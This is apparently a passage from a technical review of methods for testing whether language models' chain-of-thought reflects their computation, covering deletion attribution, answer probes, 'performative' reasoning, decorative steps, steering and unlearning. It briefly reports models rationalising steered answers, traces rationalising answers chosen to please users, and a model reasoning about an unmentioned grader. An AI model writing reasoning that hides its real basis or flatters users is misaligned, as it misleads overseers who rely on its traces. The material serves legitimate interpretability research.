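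The "structural causal model" in the paper's description therefore amounts to a list of scores from single deletions. The assumption that contributions add up matters only when the scores are used to predict the effect of several deletions. If two units both state that the decimal number is 419,430, deleting either one alone may change nothing. Both then score zero, and the model predicts that deleting both has no effect, even though it might make the later steps very improbable. If a step needs two units together, deleting either one causes the whole drop in probability, so adding their scores counts that drop twice and overestimates the effect of deleting both.

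An extended version, AttriCoT-2x, also deletes random pairs of units, with as many pairs as units. With 100 units, that covers 100 of the 4,950 possible pairs. The fit is generally no longer exact, but the equation still has no term for two units that duplicate or complete each other.

AttriCoT also differs from the KL divergence in that it uses the log probabilities of only the tokens the model wrote. For example, if a deletion leaves the written token's probability at 50% but changes those of two alternatives from 30% and 20% to 20% and 30%, the KL divergence is about 0.04 and the AttriCoT score is zero. Scoring only the written tokens suits Wei and colleagues' aim of explaining one given trace.

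### How good are the scores?

Wei and colleagues tested the methods on traces from four reasoning models solving five sets of problems, which covered mathematics, science, general knowledge and logic puzzles. For each output unit, a method ranks the earlier units by importance. They delete the highest-ranked unit, then the two highest, and so on up to 20% of the earlier units, and measure how far the average log probability of the output unit falls each time. The score is the area under the curve of this drop as more units are deleted, so a method scores well if deleting its highest-ranked units causes a large drop.

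They rewrote the masking method of Bogdan and colleagues to work with the same units and tested it with and without the logarithm. They also asked language models to rank the units. These are the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the best of the prompted rankings for each model:

| Method | DeepSeek Llama 8B | DeepSeek Qwen 14B | DeepSeek Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
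| AttriCoT | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
| AttriCoT-2x | 232.4 | 218.6 | 139.7 | 168.0 |
| Masking, with logarithm | 183.3 | 169.5 | 116.1 | 98.5 |
| Masking, without logarithm | 195.6 | 181.8 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| Best prompted ranking | 135.8 | 153.5 | 62.1 | 72.1 |

AttriCoT beats the masking method by 19% to 69% when that method uses the logarithm, but by only 3% to 19% when it doesn't. On three of the other sets, where Wei and colleagues used only the stronger variant, without the logarithm, the lead was 9% to 21%. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the lead nearly vanished. For Qwen3-8B, the masking method was slightly ahead there, 292.4 against 291.7, though the difference is well within the margin of error. The extra deletions in AttriCoT-2x rarely improved the result by more than 1%.

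The test also favours AttriCoT by design. It deletes units and measures the drop in average log probability, which is how AttriCoT computes its scores. For a single deletion, AttriCoT's first choice is by definition the unit that causes the largest drop, so no other method can beat it. The rewritten masking method also ranks units by single deletions but measures the KL divergence, so the comparison is mostly between two measures of the same deletions. The result does show that the effects of single deletions help predict the effect of deleting several units together. It doesn't show that AttriCoT reflects the model's internal computation more accurately, and Wei and colleagues don't claim that it does.

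Another method, meant to save computation, alters the attention weights in one layer and passes the result through a shortened version of the network. On GSM8K it reached at most 111, far below either deletion method, apparently because changing one layer misses much of the effect.

### Nearby steps and the question

Most of the influence in these matrices comes from nearby text. In AttriCoT's scores, a step's influence falls quickly over the first few steps and then levels off into a long tail. JeaniceK and colleagues found that sentences depend most on the one just before. A model needs recent text to continue a sentence pattern or calculation, so a strong link between neighbours is weak evidence of how the argument is structured. *ReasoningFlow* also cites earlier studies in which distance alone made measured dependencies much noisier.

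This decay can distort summaries of the matrix. If a step affects the next five steps and nothing later, its average influence is ten times larger when 10 steps remain than when 100 do. Wei and colleagues saw average influence rise steeply at the end of many traces, recognised this as an artefact, and corrected for it by giving more weight to nearby steps. *OBC-Prune* subtracts the average effect of earlier sentences to correct the opposite bias, on the grounds that these sentences have more later tokens to influence. However, its formula already divides by the number of those tokens.

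AttriCoT can also show when a model returns to the question. At the start of a trace, while the model restates the problem, units from the prompt have high scores relative to earlier output. Their relative scores then fall, and usually rise again to a peak between halfway and 80% of the way through the trace. The peak comes later on harder problems. Wei and colleagues suggest that at this point the model has found an answer and is checking it against the question, but they have not confirmed this.

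A cell can also hold an earlier step's effect on the answer at a later point in the trace. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) changes one step, stops the reasoning after a later one, and measures how much the probability of the correct answer has shifted. The later step doesn't need to be text, so this also works for models whose intermediate steps are vectors. But it doesn't explain why the model produced the later step.

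### From 20 bits to 19

Bogdan and colleagues combine their three methods on the base-16 trace. The sentence numbers below are from the full transcript, which starts at 0:

| Sentences | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | Five digits of four bits each give 20 bits |
| 12–19 | The model decides to check, and sets up a conversion to decimal |
| 20–33 | It calculates 419,430 |
| 34–41 | It finds that this number needs 19 bits |
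| 42–45 | It notices the conflict with 20 |
| 46–63 | It repeats both calculations and gets 19 again |
| 64–73 | It looks for the reason and considers leading zeros |

Resampling picks out sentence 13, the proposal to convert the number, which has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace.

The receiver heads attend strongly to sentences that begin a calculation or state a key result. Bogdan and colleagues use these sentences as the boundaries between blocks in a flowchart similar to the table above. A careful reader could draw much the same chart from the text, so the heads mainly add evidence that the model treats those sentences differently.

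Attention suppression reveals links between distant sentences. Blocking attention to sentence 12, where the model decides to check its first answer, affects sentence 43, where it reports the conflicting result of 19 bits. Sentence 43 affects sentence 65 ("So, why is there a difference?"), and sentence 12 also affects sentence 66, where the model suggests that leading zeros do not count. In the arithmetic, sentence 32, where the model first reaches 419,430, affects both sentence 46, where it decides to recheck, and sentence 59, where it concludes that the number seems correct. These links stand out from the neighbouring cells of the matrix, but they need not be the strongest influences on each sentence. Sentence 43 presumably depends more on sentence 41, where the model calculates the 19, than on sentence 12.

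Sentence 13 is not among these links, even though it matters most for the answer. Its total effect is large because it starts the conversion, but later sentences may depend little on it directly. By sentence 19, the model has written out the sum of powers of 16 and can continue the calculation from there.

The link from sentence 12 to sentence 66 is the most interesting, because it spans more than 50 sentences and connects a possible problem to its solution. Sentence 12 already mentions "any leading zero that might affect the bit count", so the model may be returning to an idea it had set aside. It may also be repeating a phrase, as in the drug case. Both could be true, since copying the phrase could be how the model recovers the idea. Bogdan and colleagues describe sentence 66 as the resolution of the conflict, but the model goes back to "5×4=20 bits" two sentences later and has still not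 settled on an answer in sentence 71.

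## When does the model settle on its answer?

In the base-16 trace, the model writes another 32 sentences after it first calculates the correct answer of 19 bits. Those sentences could be a real check, or the answer could already be fixed. To find out which, researchers estimate at each point in a trace which answer the model will end up giving.

### Three ways to predict the answer early

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three estimates on two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 120 billion. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad academic test, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Each question has four options. All three methods predict the option that the model will eventually choose, whether or not it is correct:

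- **An attention probe** makes the prediction from the activations so far.
- **Forced answering** here compares the probabilities that the model gives to the four letters.
- **A monitor**, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the question and the trace so far. Its instructions forbid it to solve the question and tell it to reply "N/A" unless the text leans towards an option.

An ordinary linear probe reads the activation of a single token. An attention probe first takes a weighted average over all tokens so far. If hₛ is the activation of token *s* at one layer, a simple version is

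aₛ = exp(q · hₛ) / Σᵣ exp(q · hᵣ)

scores = W · Σₛ aₛhₛ

Training determines both q, which controls how much each token counts, and W, which turns the weighted average into a score for each option. Boppana and colleagues trained one probe per layer on traces cut at random points, so that each probe would work anywhere in a trace.

With averaging, the best attention probe was right 88.0% of the time across all positions on R1's MMLU traces, compared with 31.9% for the best linear probe, which is close to chance. Boppana and colleagues conclude that the model carries information about its answer only at particular tokens. A linear probe at an arbitrary token therefore usually misses it, while an attention probe can use earlier tokens. Those tokens may be much earlier in the trace. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) averaged over only the latest 64 tokens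 of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. A quarter of the way through the trace, their probe was right 29.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for always guessing the most common letter.

Looking back at earlier tokens also makes a steady prediction harder to interpret. The prediction at sentence 50 may depend on a token from sentence 2, so it does not show that the model is still using that information.

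Boppana and colleagues also trained an attention probe on random answers, to check that the probe wasn't learning to solve the questions itself. It scored 28.2%, but this is weak evidence, because random answers to some questions contain no information about the answers to others, and even a very powerful probe would have failed. The probe's simplicity is better evidence that it wasn't solving the questions.

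### The performativity rate

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were not. On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, and the monitor reached similar accuracy later. For R1 on GPQA-Diamond, the accuracy of all three methods started near chance and rose together.

To put a number on this, they fit a smooth curve to each method's accuracy, measure the slopes in bins of 5% of the trace, and average the difference:

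performativity rate = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 80% to 95% over a trace, while the monitor's rises from 35% to 92%. If the trace has length 1, the slopes are 0.15 and 0.57, and the rate is the difference between them, 0.42. The same formula works with forced answering in place of the probe.

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
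|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The rate measures how much the gap narrows, not how large it is. If the probe stayed 40 points ahead of the monitor throughout, the rate would be zero, even though the text never revealed what the probe could detect. For R1 on GPQA-Diamond, the curves also start close together, so the low rate does mean that the text reveals the answer about as early as the probe detects it.

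Boppana and colleagues summarise the results as performative reasoning on easy questions and genuine reasoning on hard ones. That fits R1 much better than GPT-OSS, whose rate of performative reasoning on GPQA-Diamond is still about half its rate on MMLU. The GPT-OSS probe, trained only on MMLU, had an accuracy of 50.7% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 67.8% for R1's, but forced answering, which needs no training, shows much the same pattern.

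Probe accuracy also rose with model size. Averaged over all positions on MMLU, it was 55% for a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, 64% for 7 billion, 72% for 14 billion and 73% for 32 billion. For the smallest model, accuracy stayed near chance at first and rose sharply only in the second half of the trace. A larger model can presumably answer more of the questions before it starts reasoning. The comparison is rough, because the distilled models have a different architecture from the full R1, and the probes for most layers of the 14-billion-parameter model failed to learn.

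### Changes of mind and early stopping

If the model has already settled on an answer, sentences such as "Wait, let me reconsider" might not reflect real reconsideration. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark every point where R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. These traces had 0.020 such points per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. The paper's abstract says that these points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction, but the confident traces still had them at about half the rate of the others, which is a much weaker pattern. The points also didn't reliably come just before or after changes in the probe's prediction.

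Individual traces can be clearer. When R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant, it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe stayed above 90% for the same option. In a question about Python 3, the probe initially predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38, the trace turned to the difference between the versions, and the probe's prediction changed at the same point.

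The probe can also save computation by stopping the model once the probe's confidence is high enough. The abstract reports savings of up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. But in the detailed results for R1, stopping at 95% confidence on MMLU saved 68% of tokens, and stopping at 80% confidence on GPQA-Diamond saved 50%. R1 kept 97% of its original accuracy in both cases.

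### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, look for the single sentence at which the answer settles. They force an answer after every sentence and record the model's confidence pᵢ, which is the probability of the answer's first token. Here p₀ is the confidence without any reasoning and pₙ the confidence after the full trace. The threshold lies halfway between them:

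τ = p₀ + ½(pₙ − p₀)

If confidence starts at 0.2 and ends at 0.9, the threshold is 0.55. Below it, the model has no guess. Above it, the forced answer is either a mid-guess, which differs from the final answer, or the final guess. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence:

i* = the *i* for which pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁ is largest

The paper's main text uses the most likely first token at each point, while its appendix uses the first token of the final answer. In the main text's version, the largest rise could in principle mark an intermediate answer that the model later drops.

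In a 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model on competition mathematics, the largest rise in a trace was typically 4.6 times the second largest. This ratio suggests a sudden decision, whereas a largest rise alone would not, because every trace has one.

The study excludes traces where the model answers correctly without reasoning, where reasoning raises its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5, or where different answers share a first token. For example, 49 and 420 can both begin with the token "4". The last rule removes about 9% of traces overall, but 57% of Gemma 4's traces on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

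In the remaining traces, Gemma 4 often reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of the tokens, and GPT-OSS after 43% to 68%. Scalena and colleagues find that model family matters more than task difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues emphasise difficulty. This disagreement may arise because the exclusions remove the questions that are easiest for each model.

After the boundary, confidence stayed above the threshold in every trace. Scalena and colleagues call these later steps epiphenomenal, meaning that they accompany the answer without affecting it. To test this, they changed a share of the numbers in GPT-OSS's AIME traces by up to 5 and forced an answer. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same:

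| Share of numbers changed | Changes before the boundary, later text removed | Changes after the boundary, full trace kept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly matters more, but the comparison is uneven because removing the later text also removes any chance to repair the damage. The later text can also matter, since changing half of its numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs.

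Sentences began with words such as "wait" and "check" about as often after the boundary as before it. This is compatible with Boppana and colleagues' result, because traces in which the model is less certain may contain more hedging overall, even if the hedging continues after the answer has settled.

Scalena and colleagues also trained a probe to detect the boundary during generation. When GPT-OSS stopped as soon as the probe indicated a final guess, it kept 89% of its accuracy on the mathematics problems and saved 39% of the tokens. Waiting for five such predictions in a row kept 98% and saved 26%. On logic puzzles, the probe saved only 6% of the tokens, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

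### A step-by-step comparison with the text

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to activations from earlier layers. This requires neither a trained probe nor a forced answer. They count the model as committed when the correct answer's first token has a probability above 0.3, and they check whether the correct answer has already appeared in the text. Across nine models and seven sets of problems, the two signals agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the 168,302 detected mismatches, the internal signal barely changed while the text continued.

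These figures depend heavily on the definitions. A trace that merely lists the correct option while comparing all the options can count as having reached the answer. If the correct answer never comes up, both signals stay off and count as agreeing perfectly.

The study's intervention is more informative. Cutting a trace at a step where the signal barely moved gave 7.8 points higher accuracy than cutting it at a random step. Replacing the text of such steps also left accuracy essentially unchanged, so many of them seem unnecessary for the final answer. However, agreement tended to be lower where reasoning improved accuracy most (r = −0.42), which does not fit the idea that text and answer move together on tasks that need reasoning. That correlation depends largely on one set of planning problems, and a rank-based version was not statistically significant.

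### Does a readable answer mean the rest is for show?

A probe can predict a model's answer before the written reasoning begins. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes on the last token before the reasoning, using five small chat models and four kinds of yes-or-no question. The AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, was above 0.9 for most combinations of model and question type. It was only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction, where written reasoning helped most.

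For questions about anachronisms, the answer could be predicted in advance with an AUC of about 0.99 or higher in every model. Yet when Cox and colleagues replaced a correct trace with one that argued for the opposite answer, every model switched its answer more than half the time.

They also added the probe's direction to the activations while the model was writing. This changed answers more often than adding a random direction of the same size. In one case the model justified its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. The direction therefore affects behaviour, but the researchers also added it at the answer, so part of the effect may have bypassed the reasoning. The technique had little success in the one reasoning model they tried. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment on reasoning models' decisions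 about whether to call an external tool. The intervention reversed 7% to 79% of the decisions, depending on the model and task, and the models often rationalised the change in their traces.

A probe may also be reading something other than a decision. Just before a model writes the name of a candidate answer, its activations must contain what it needs to produce that name. Han and colleagues therefore trained two probes at the same positions, one for the next candidate the model mentions and one for its final answer. They looked only at positions where the two differ. The table gives each probe's accuracy in percentage points above its baseline:

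| Model and task | Next candidate | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, artificial puzzles | 73.2 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, artificial puzzles | 62.3 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 23.0 | 62.8 |

On the puzzles, the probes could decode little except the next candidate. In another puzzle experiment, Han and colleagues replaced the activation before one candidate's name with the activation from before another's. The model then named the other candidate 70% of the time, but its final answer almost never changed.

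The MMLU result supports Boppana and colleagues and, like theirs, comes from a reasoning model and a probe that averages over the whole trace. The probe could predict the final answer before any option appeared in the trace, and when the model was wrong, the probe usually predicted the model's answer rather than the correct one. Han and colleagues cannot say what reverses the order because the two settings differ in many ways. They attempted a matched comparison, but it failed because some probes did not train properly.

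On multiple-choice questions, a probe can often predict the model's eventual answer early, but the model would not necessarily give that answer if forced to respond at that point. Dalton makes this distinction after finding that forced answers in column addition usually became reliably correct only near the end of the trace. A later check can also matter even when the model already has an answer. Suppose that after the base-16 model first arrives at 20 bits, a forced answer is 20 with 90% confidence, and that the conversion to decimal then changes it to 19. Measured by confidence in 19, the conversion comes before the boundary and counts as reasoning that matters. If the first total had been 19, the same conversion would have confirmed it and would count as epiphenomenal.

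A check that confirms the answer leaves it unchanged, as empty text would. Telling the two apart requires testing what happens when the answer is wrong, for example by inserting a wrong total into the trace and resampling from there. If the model regularly corrects the total, the checks can fix errors, even if most of them leave the answer unchanged. A related test for decorative steps disturbs a step and measures whether the answer changes. Scalena and colleagues warn against treating the text after the boundary as useless, since they measured only its effect on a forced answer.

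### Turning activations into sentences

A probe can only output labels from its training data. Two newer methods describe activations in ordinary language, and these descriptions could in principle show what a model is doing while it repeats a calculation.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model, called an activation oracle, to answer questions about another model's activations. The researcher records activations, inserts them at placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt and adds a question. The results on reasoning have been poor so far. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports performance at or near chance on three tasks. When asked to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model had written any of it, the oracle gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was. It could not reliably recognise traces that rationalised an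 answer chosen to please the user, or identify what information was missing from a logic puzzle. It did better at explaining why a model backtracked, but mostly seemed to repeat keywords from the nearby text. *building better activation oracles* tries to prevent this by training the oracle on questions about the model's own traces that cannot be answered from the nearby text.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that explains activations without needing questions about them. One model writes a description of an activation, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, but these may not be useful explanations, since repeating the preceding text could also help the second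 model.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, report that Anthropic used the method while training Claude Opus 4.8 and found cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned. In their own tests, Qwen3-8B had to answer mathematics problems immediately, without writing out its reasoning, and a judge checked whether the method's description named a plausible technique. The named technique could be plausible without being the one the model used. Scores also fell with longer training, even as the reconstructions improved.

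Because describing every token of a long trace takes too much compute, Bazzani and Mossing averaged activations over stretches of text. This preserved information present throughout a stretch but diluted anything confined to a few tokens. They also tested whether descriptions could show that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, but none of their improvements to the method helped much with this. A finding they cite may explain why. Karvonen and colleagues found that several activation-based methods, including this one, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

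## Does the model use what a step says?

Researchers can test whether a model uses a check that only confirms its answer by corrupting the numbers before the check, leaving the check itself correct, and seeing whether the model still reaches the right answer. Other researchers leave the reasoning text unchanged and train the model to unlearn the information in a step. The two approaches often give different results, mainly because a fact can be in the reasoning text, in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or in both.

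### Small changes to the numbers

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, score each sentence of a trace by how much the answer depends on it. They alter a sentence by adding a random nonzero whole number between −3 and 3 to each number in it, so "5 × 4 = 20" might become "7 × 3 = 21". If a sentence has no numbers, they delete it.

To compute this True-Thinking Score, they first force an answer after the complete trace and call it y*. They then cut the trace right after the sentence, force an answer again, and record the probability of y*. They do this with the original and the altered sentence, first with the earlier text intact and then with the numbers in the earlier text altered as well:

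necessity = p(y* | intact text, original step) − p(y* | intact text, altered step)

sufficiency = p(y* | altered text, original step) − p(y* | altered text, altered step)

score = ½ · (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

Necessity shows whether the answer depends on the step when everything before it is in place, while sufficiency shows whether the step can produce the answer when the earlier numbers are wrong. Because of the absolute values, a step that makes the model less likely to answer y* counts as much as one that makes it more likely to.

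In the base-16 trace, the model works out twice that the number has 19 bits. Suppose we test the sentence that states this result the second time, and the probability of the answer 19 comes out as follows (the figures are invented):

| Earlier text | Original step | Altered step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Numbers altered | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The score is (0.02 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.31. The step is not necessary, because the model has already written 19 once, but it is largely sufficient, because it brings the model back to 19 when the earlier numbers are wrong. A method that altered only the step would give the step a score of 0.02.

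A step can also be necessary but not sufficient. "Subtract 1 from the total" may be necessary to reach 19 when the total is 20, but it cannot lead to 19 if the total is changed to 22. Such a step scores at most 0.5 because one of its two effects is zero.

### How many steps are decorative?

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it has almost no effect, and use a cut-off score of 0.005 in their main results. The two absolute effects of such a step add up to at most 0.01, so altering the step changes the probability by no more than one percentage point in either context.

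On the MATH problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps fell below the cut-off, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B, which had the highest average score. Most of the low-scoring steps were calculations. On AIME problems, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's steps scored an average of about 0.03, and only 6.4% scored above 0.3.

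Some low-scoring steps were checks. In one geometry problem, the model found that the side of an octagon was 10√2 − 10 ≈ 4.142 inches, wrote "Wait, but let me compute" and worked out the same number to more decimal places. Every sentence of this check scored below 0.005, so the check had little effect even after the researchers corrupted the numbers before it. However, they kept the check as the model had first written it, so it no longer matched those numbers. A model that wrote a new check after the corrupted numbers might notice the error.

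The word "decorative" also claims more than the score can show, because a step can matter a great deal and still score near zero:

- **The change may be too small.** Adding 3 to 419,430 gives 419,433, which also has 19 bits. A model that relied entirely on this number would still answer 19.
- **The effect may come later.** Forced answers undervalue plans, such as the one to convert the base-16 number to decimal. Zhao and colleagues find that later steps score higher on average, which forced answers could produce by themselves.
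- **The model may correct the change.** A model that reads "5 × 4 = 21" may have used the sentence and simply recognised the mistake. As with other text that the model would not have written itself, a weak reaction is hard to interpret.
- **The model may not need a trace at all.** If it can answer an easy question immediately, every step will score low, whatever it contributes on harder questions.

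A high score can be misleading too. If an experimenter changes "So the number has 19 bits" to "21 bits" and then forces the model to answer, it may just copy the 21. The model has used the step, but calling this "true thinking" overstates what it did.

The pruning test better supports the weaker claim that many steps are unnecessary. With Nemotron3-Super-120B on MATH, deleting up to half of the steps, lowest-scoring first, preserved most of the accuracy, while deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the highest-scoring steps probably include those that state the result.

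A training experiment avoids that problem because the model has to write a new trace. Zhao and colleagues trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 traces from which they had removed the lower-scoring half of the steps. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while its average trace shrank from 732 to 488 tokens. That is a 33% reduction, although the paper reports it as 66%. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 76% to 87% and length fell from 349 to 279 tokens.

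### Making a model use or ignore a step

Zhao and colleagues also looked for a difference between used and unused steps in the model's activations. They recorded the activation *h* at the last token of each step and computed

v = mean of *h* over steps scoring at least 0.9 − mean of *h* over steps scoring 0.

They call *v* the TrueThinking direction. Adding it at one layer to the activations of every token in a step should make the model use that step, and subtracting it should make the model ignore the step.

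The first test used cases where the model answered correctly despite an altered step, and the researchers added *v* to see whether the answer became wrong. The second used cases where the altered step had caused a wrong answer, and they subtracted *v* to see whether the answer became right. The table shows how often *v* flipped the answer on MATH, compared with how often a random vector of the same size did. The direction came from a different set of competition problems, and each figure is for the layer where the vector worked best.

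| Model | Use the step: TrueThinking | Use the step: random | Ignore the step: TrueThinking | Ignore the step: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Qwen 7B | 49.8% | 2.0% | 69.2% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek Llama 8B | 14.0% | 5.0% | 54.2% | 47.9% |
| Nemotron | 59.5% | 21.5% | 56.3% | 44.6% |

The evidence that *v* can make a model ignore a step is weak for two of the three models. Random vectors did nearly as well, because almost any disturbance of a misleading step can stop it from misleading the model. The first test separates *v* from random vectors much more clearly, but it counts every wrong answer as a success. It does not check whether the new answer matches the altered numbers, as it should if *v* made the model follow the altered step.

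Two other results fit the researchers' interpretation better. Adding *v* increased attention to the step by 193% on average, and subtracting it reduced attention by 32%. The researchers also collected cases where the model had followed earlier errors and ignored a correct check. Adding *v* to the check corrected up to 51% of these answers, which is hard to explain as general damage.

The direction's meaning is less clear, and it may partly represent "this is the answer" instead of "use this step". A step can average 0.9 only if both of its effects are at least 0.8, so altering it must nearly always change the answer, whatever comes before it. Sentences that state the result are the most likely to behave this way.

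### Forgetting a step

Changing the text leaves the model's knowledge in place. If an experimenter changes "each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits" to "five bits", the model can still recall the correct fact. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore change the weights. Their method, FUR, works as follows:

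1. Let the model write a trace, and separately let it answer the same question without one.
2. Take a fresh copy of the model and train it to make one sentence of the trace less likely.
3. Ask the copy to answer the question without writing a trace.
4. Repeat this for each sentence. A step counts as faithful if forgetting it changes the answer, and a trace counts as faithful if at least one of its steps does.

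The training in step 2 minimises the loss

L = (2/β) · ln(1 + r^β) + D(π ‖ π₀), with r = π(s) / π₀(s).

Here π₀ is the original model, π is the copy, and *r* is the ratio of the probabilities they assign to the sentence *s*, given the text before it. The first term falls as the sentence becomes less likely. The second is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions on four steps from other traces, and it discourages the copy from changing in other ways.

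Tutek and colleagues set β to 0.1 and run five iterations. The pressure to lower the sentence's log probability is 2r^β / (1 + r^β), which falls from 1 at the start to about 0.77 once the sentence is a hundred times less likely. Training targets only content words, such as nouns, verbs and numbers, because otherwise the copy often lost the ability to write out reasoning. It also changes only one matrix in each layer's feed-forward network, the part of the layer that processes each token separately and that earlier research linked to stored facts.

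The study covers Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3-mini. The questions come from ARC-Challenge and OpenbookQA (both school science), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps) and a set about whether statements on sport are plausible. The traces averaged six to nine sentences. With FUR, forgetting at least one step changed the answer for 22% to 71% of questions, depending on the model and dataset. For comparison, the researchers inserted a mistake into the text of one step at a time, which changed the answer for 16% to 65% of questions. FUR had the higher rate in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

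These rates partly reflect the number of attempts to change the answer by forgetting a sentence. If forgetting any one sentence had a 3% chance of changing the answer through accidental damage, a trace of eight sentences would count as faithful 22% of the time. The results for single steps are more convincing because forgetting one step changed the answer to its own question in 8% to 32% of cases, but changed the answers to unrelated questions in only about 0.5% to 5%. General ability, measured by MMLU, hardly changed.

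But an unrelated question is a lenient comparison, because training a model to forget a sentence about friction and brakes may also weaken other knowledge about brakes that it needs for the answer. To rule this out, one could make the model forget a true sentence on the same subject that wasn't in the trace.

Tutek and colleagues also report that settings with more effective unlearning changed more answers (r = 0.94), and take this as a sign that the traces are generally faithful. However, stronger training also damaged the model more. At the highest learning rate for Phi-3 on ARC-Challenge, unlearning affected 97% of traces but changed 41% of answers to unrelated questions. The correlation would look much the same if this damage caused many of the answer changes.

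### Only when the two answers match

FUR applies only to questions that the model answers the same way with and without a trace. The copy answers without a trace, so if the two original answers differed, the test would examine an answer that the trace did not produce. FUR therefore cannot explain improvements that come from writing out the reasoning, such as the rise in Phi-3's accuracy on the sports questions from 61% without a trace to 79% with one.

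The copy's input also never includes the unlearned step. FUR therefore tests whether the knowledge behind a step supports an answer the model can give immediately. It doesn't test whether the model uses the step's text while reasoning. Tutek and colleagues call the property they measure parametric faithfulness, meaning agreement between the trace and the model's parameters. They contrast it with contextual faithfulness, which researchers test by changing the text.

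If the answer does not change, the unlearning may have failed, the model may have had another way to reach the answer, or the step may have been irrelevant. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their rates as a lower bound on the share of faithful traces, provided that the intended forgetting caused the answers to change.

When the answer changed, the reasoning often changed too. In cases where the copy gave the same new answer with and without a trace, GPT-4o-mini judged that 67% to 94% of the new traces supported a different answer from the original trace. People were poor at predicting which steps mattered. When 15 volunteers rated how strongly 100 steps supported the answer, their ratings correlated at only 0.15 with the effect of forgetting the step.

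### Forgetting a step in its context

A mathematical step usually builds on earlier results, so an answer given without a trace may reveal little about it. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, use the same kind of unlearning but keep the earlier text. They cut the trace just before a paragraph and force an answer *a*. They then train a copy of the model to make the paragraph less likely at that point, and compare how much probability the two models give to *a*:

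credit = | ℓ₀(a) − ℓ₁(a) |

Here ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ are the average log probabilities of the answer's tokens under the original model and the copy. If the average falls from −0.2 to −0.9, the credit is 0.7, and the typical probability of a token falls from 82% to 41%.

Neither model sees the paragraph when it gives the answer. The idea is that the model may already anticipate the paragraph, and that this supports its current answer. Li and colleagues argue that the method therefore detects useful preparation. However, it can do so only if the model anticipates what the preparation will lead to. Just before the base-16 model proposes converting to decimal, its forced answer might well be 20. Forgetting the proposal might not change its confidence in 20, so the step that later leads to 19 could get no credit.

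The experiments used DeepSeek models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. In 50 correct traces from the 7-billion-parameter model, deleting the paragraphs with the lowest credit generally preserved accuracy better than deleting those ranked lowest by attention or by the model's uncertainty while writing them. Li and colleagues always removed the paragraph that stated the answer, so the model could not copy it. In a separate test, making the model forget high-credit paragraphs changed its answers much more often than making it forget low-credit ones. Both had similar effects on accuracy on 25 unrelated problems.

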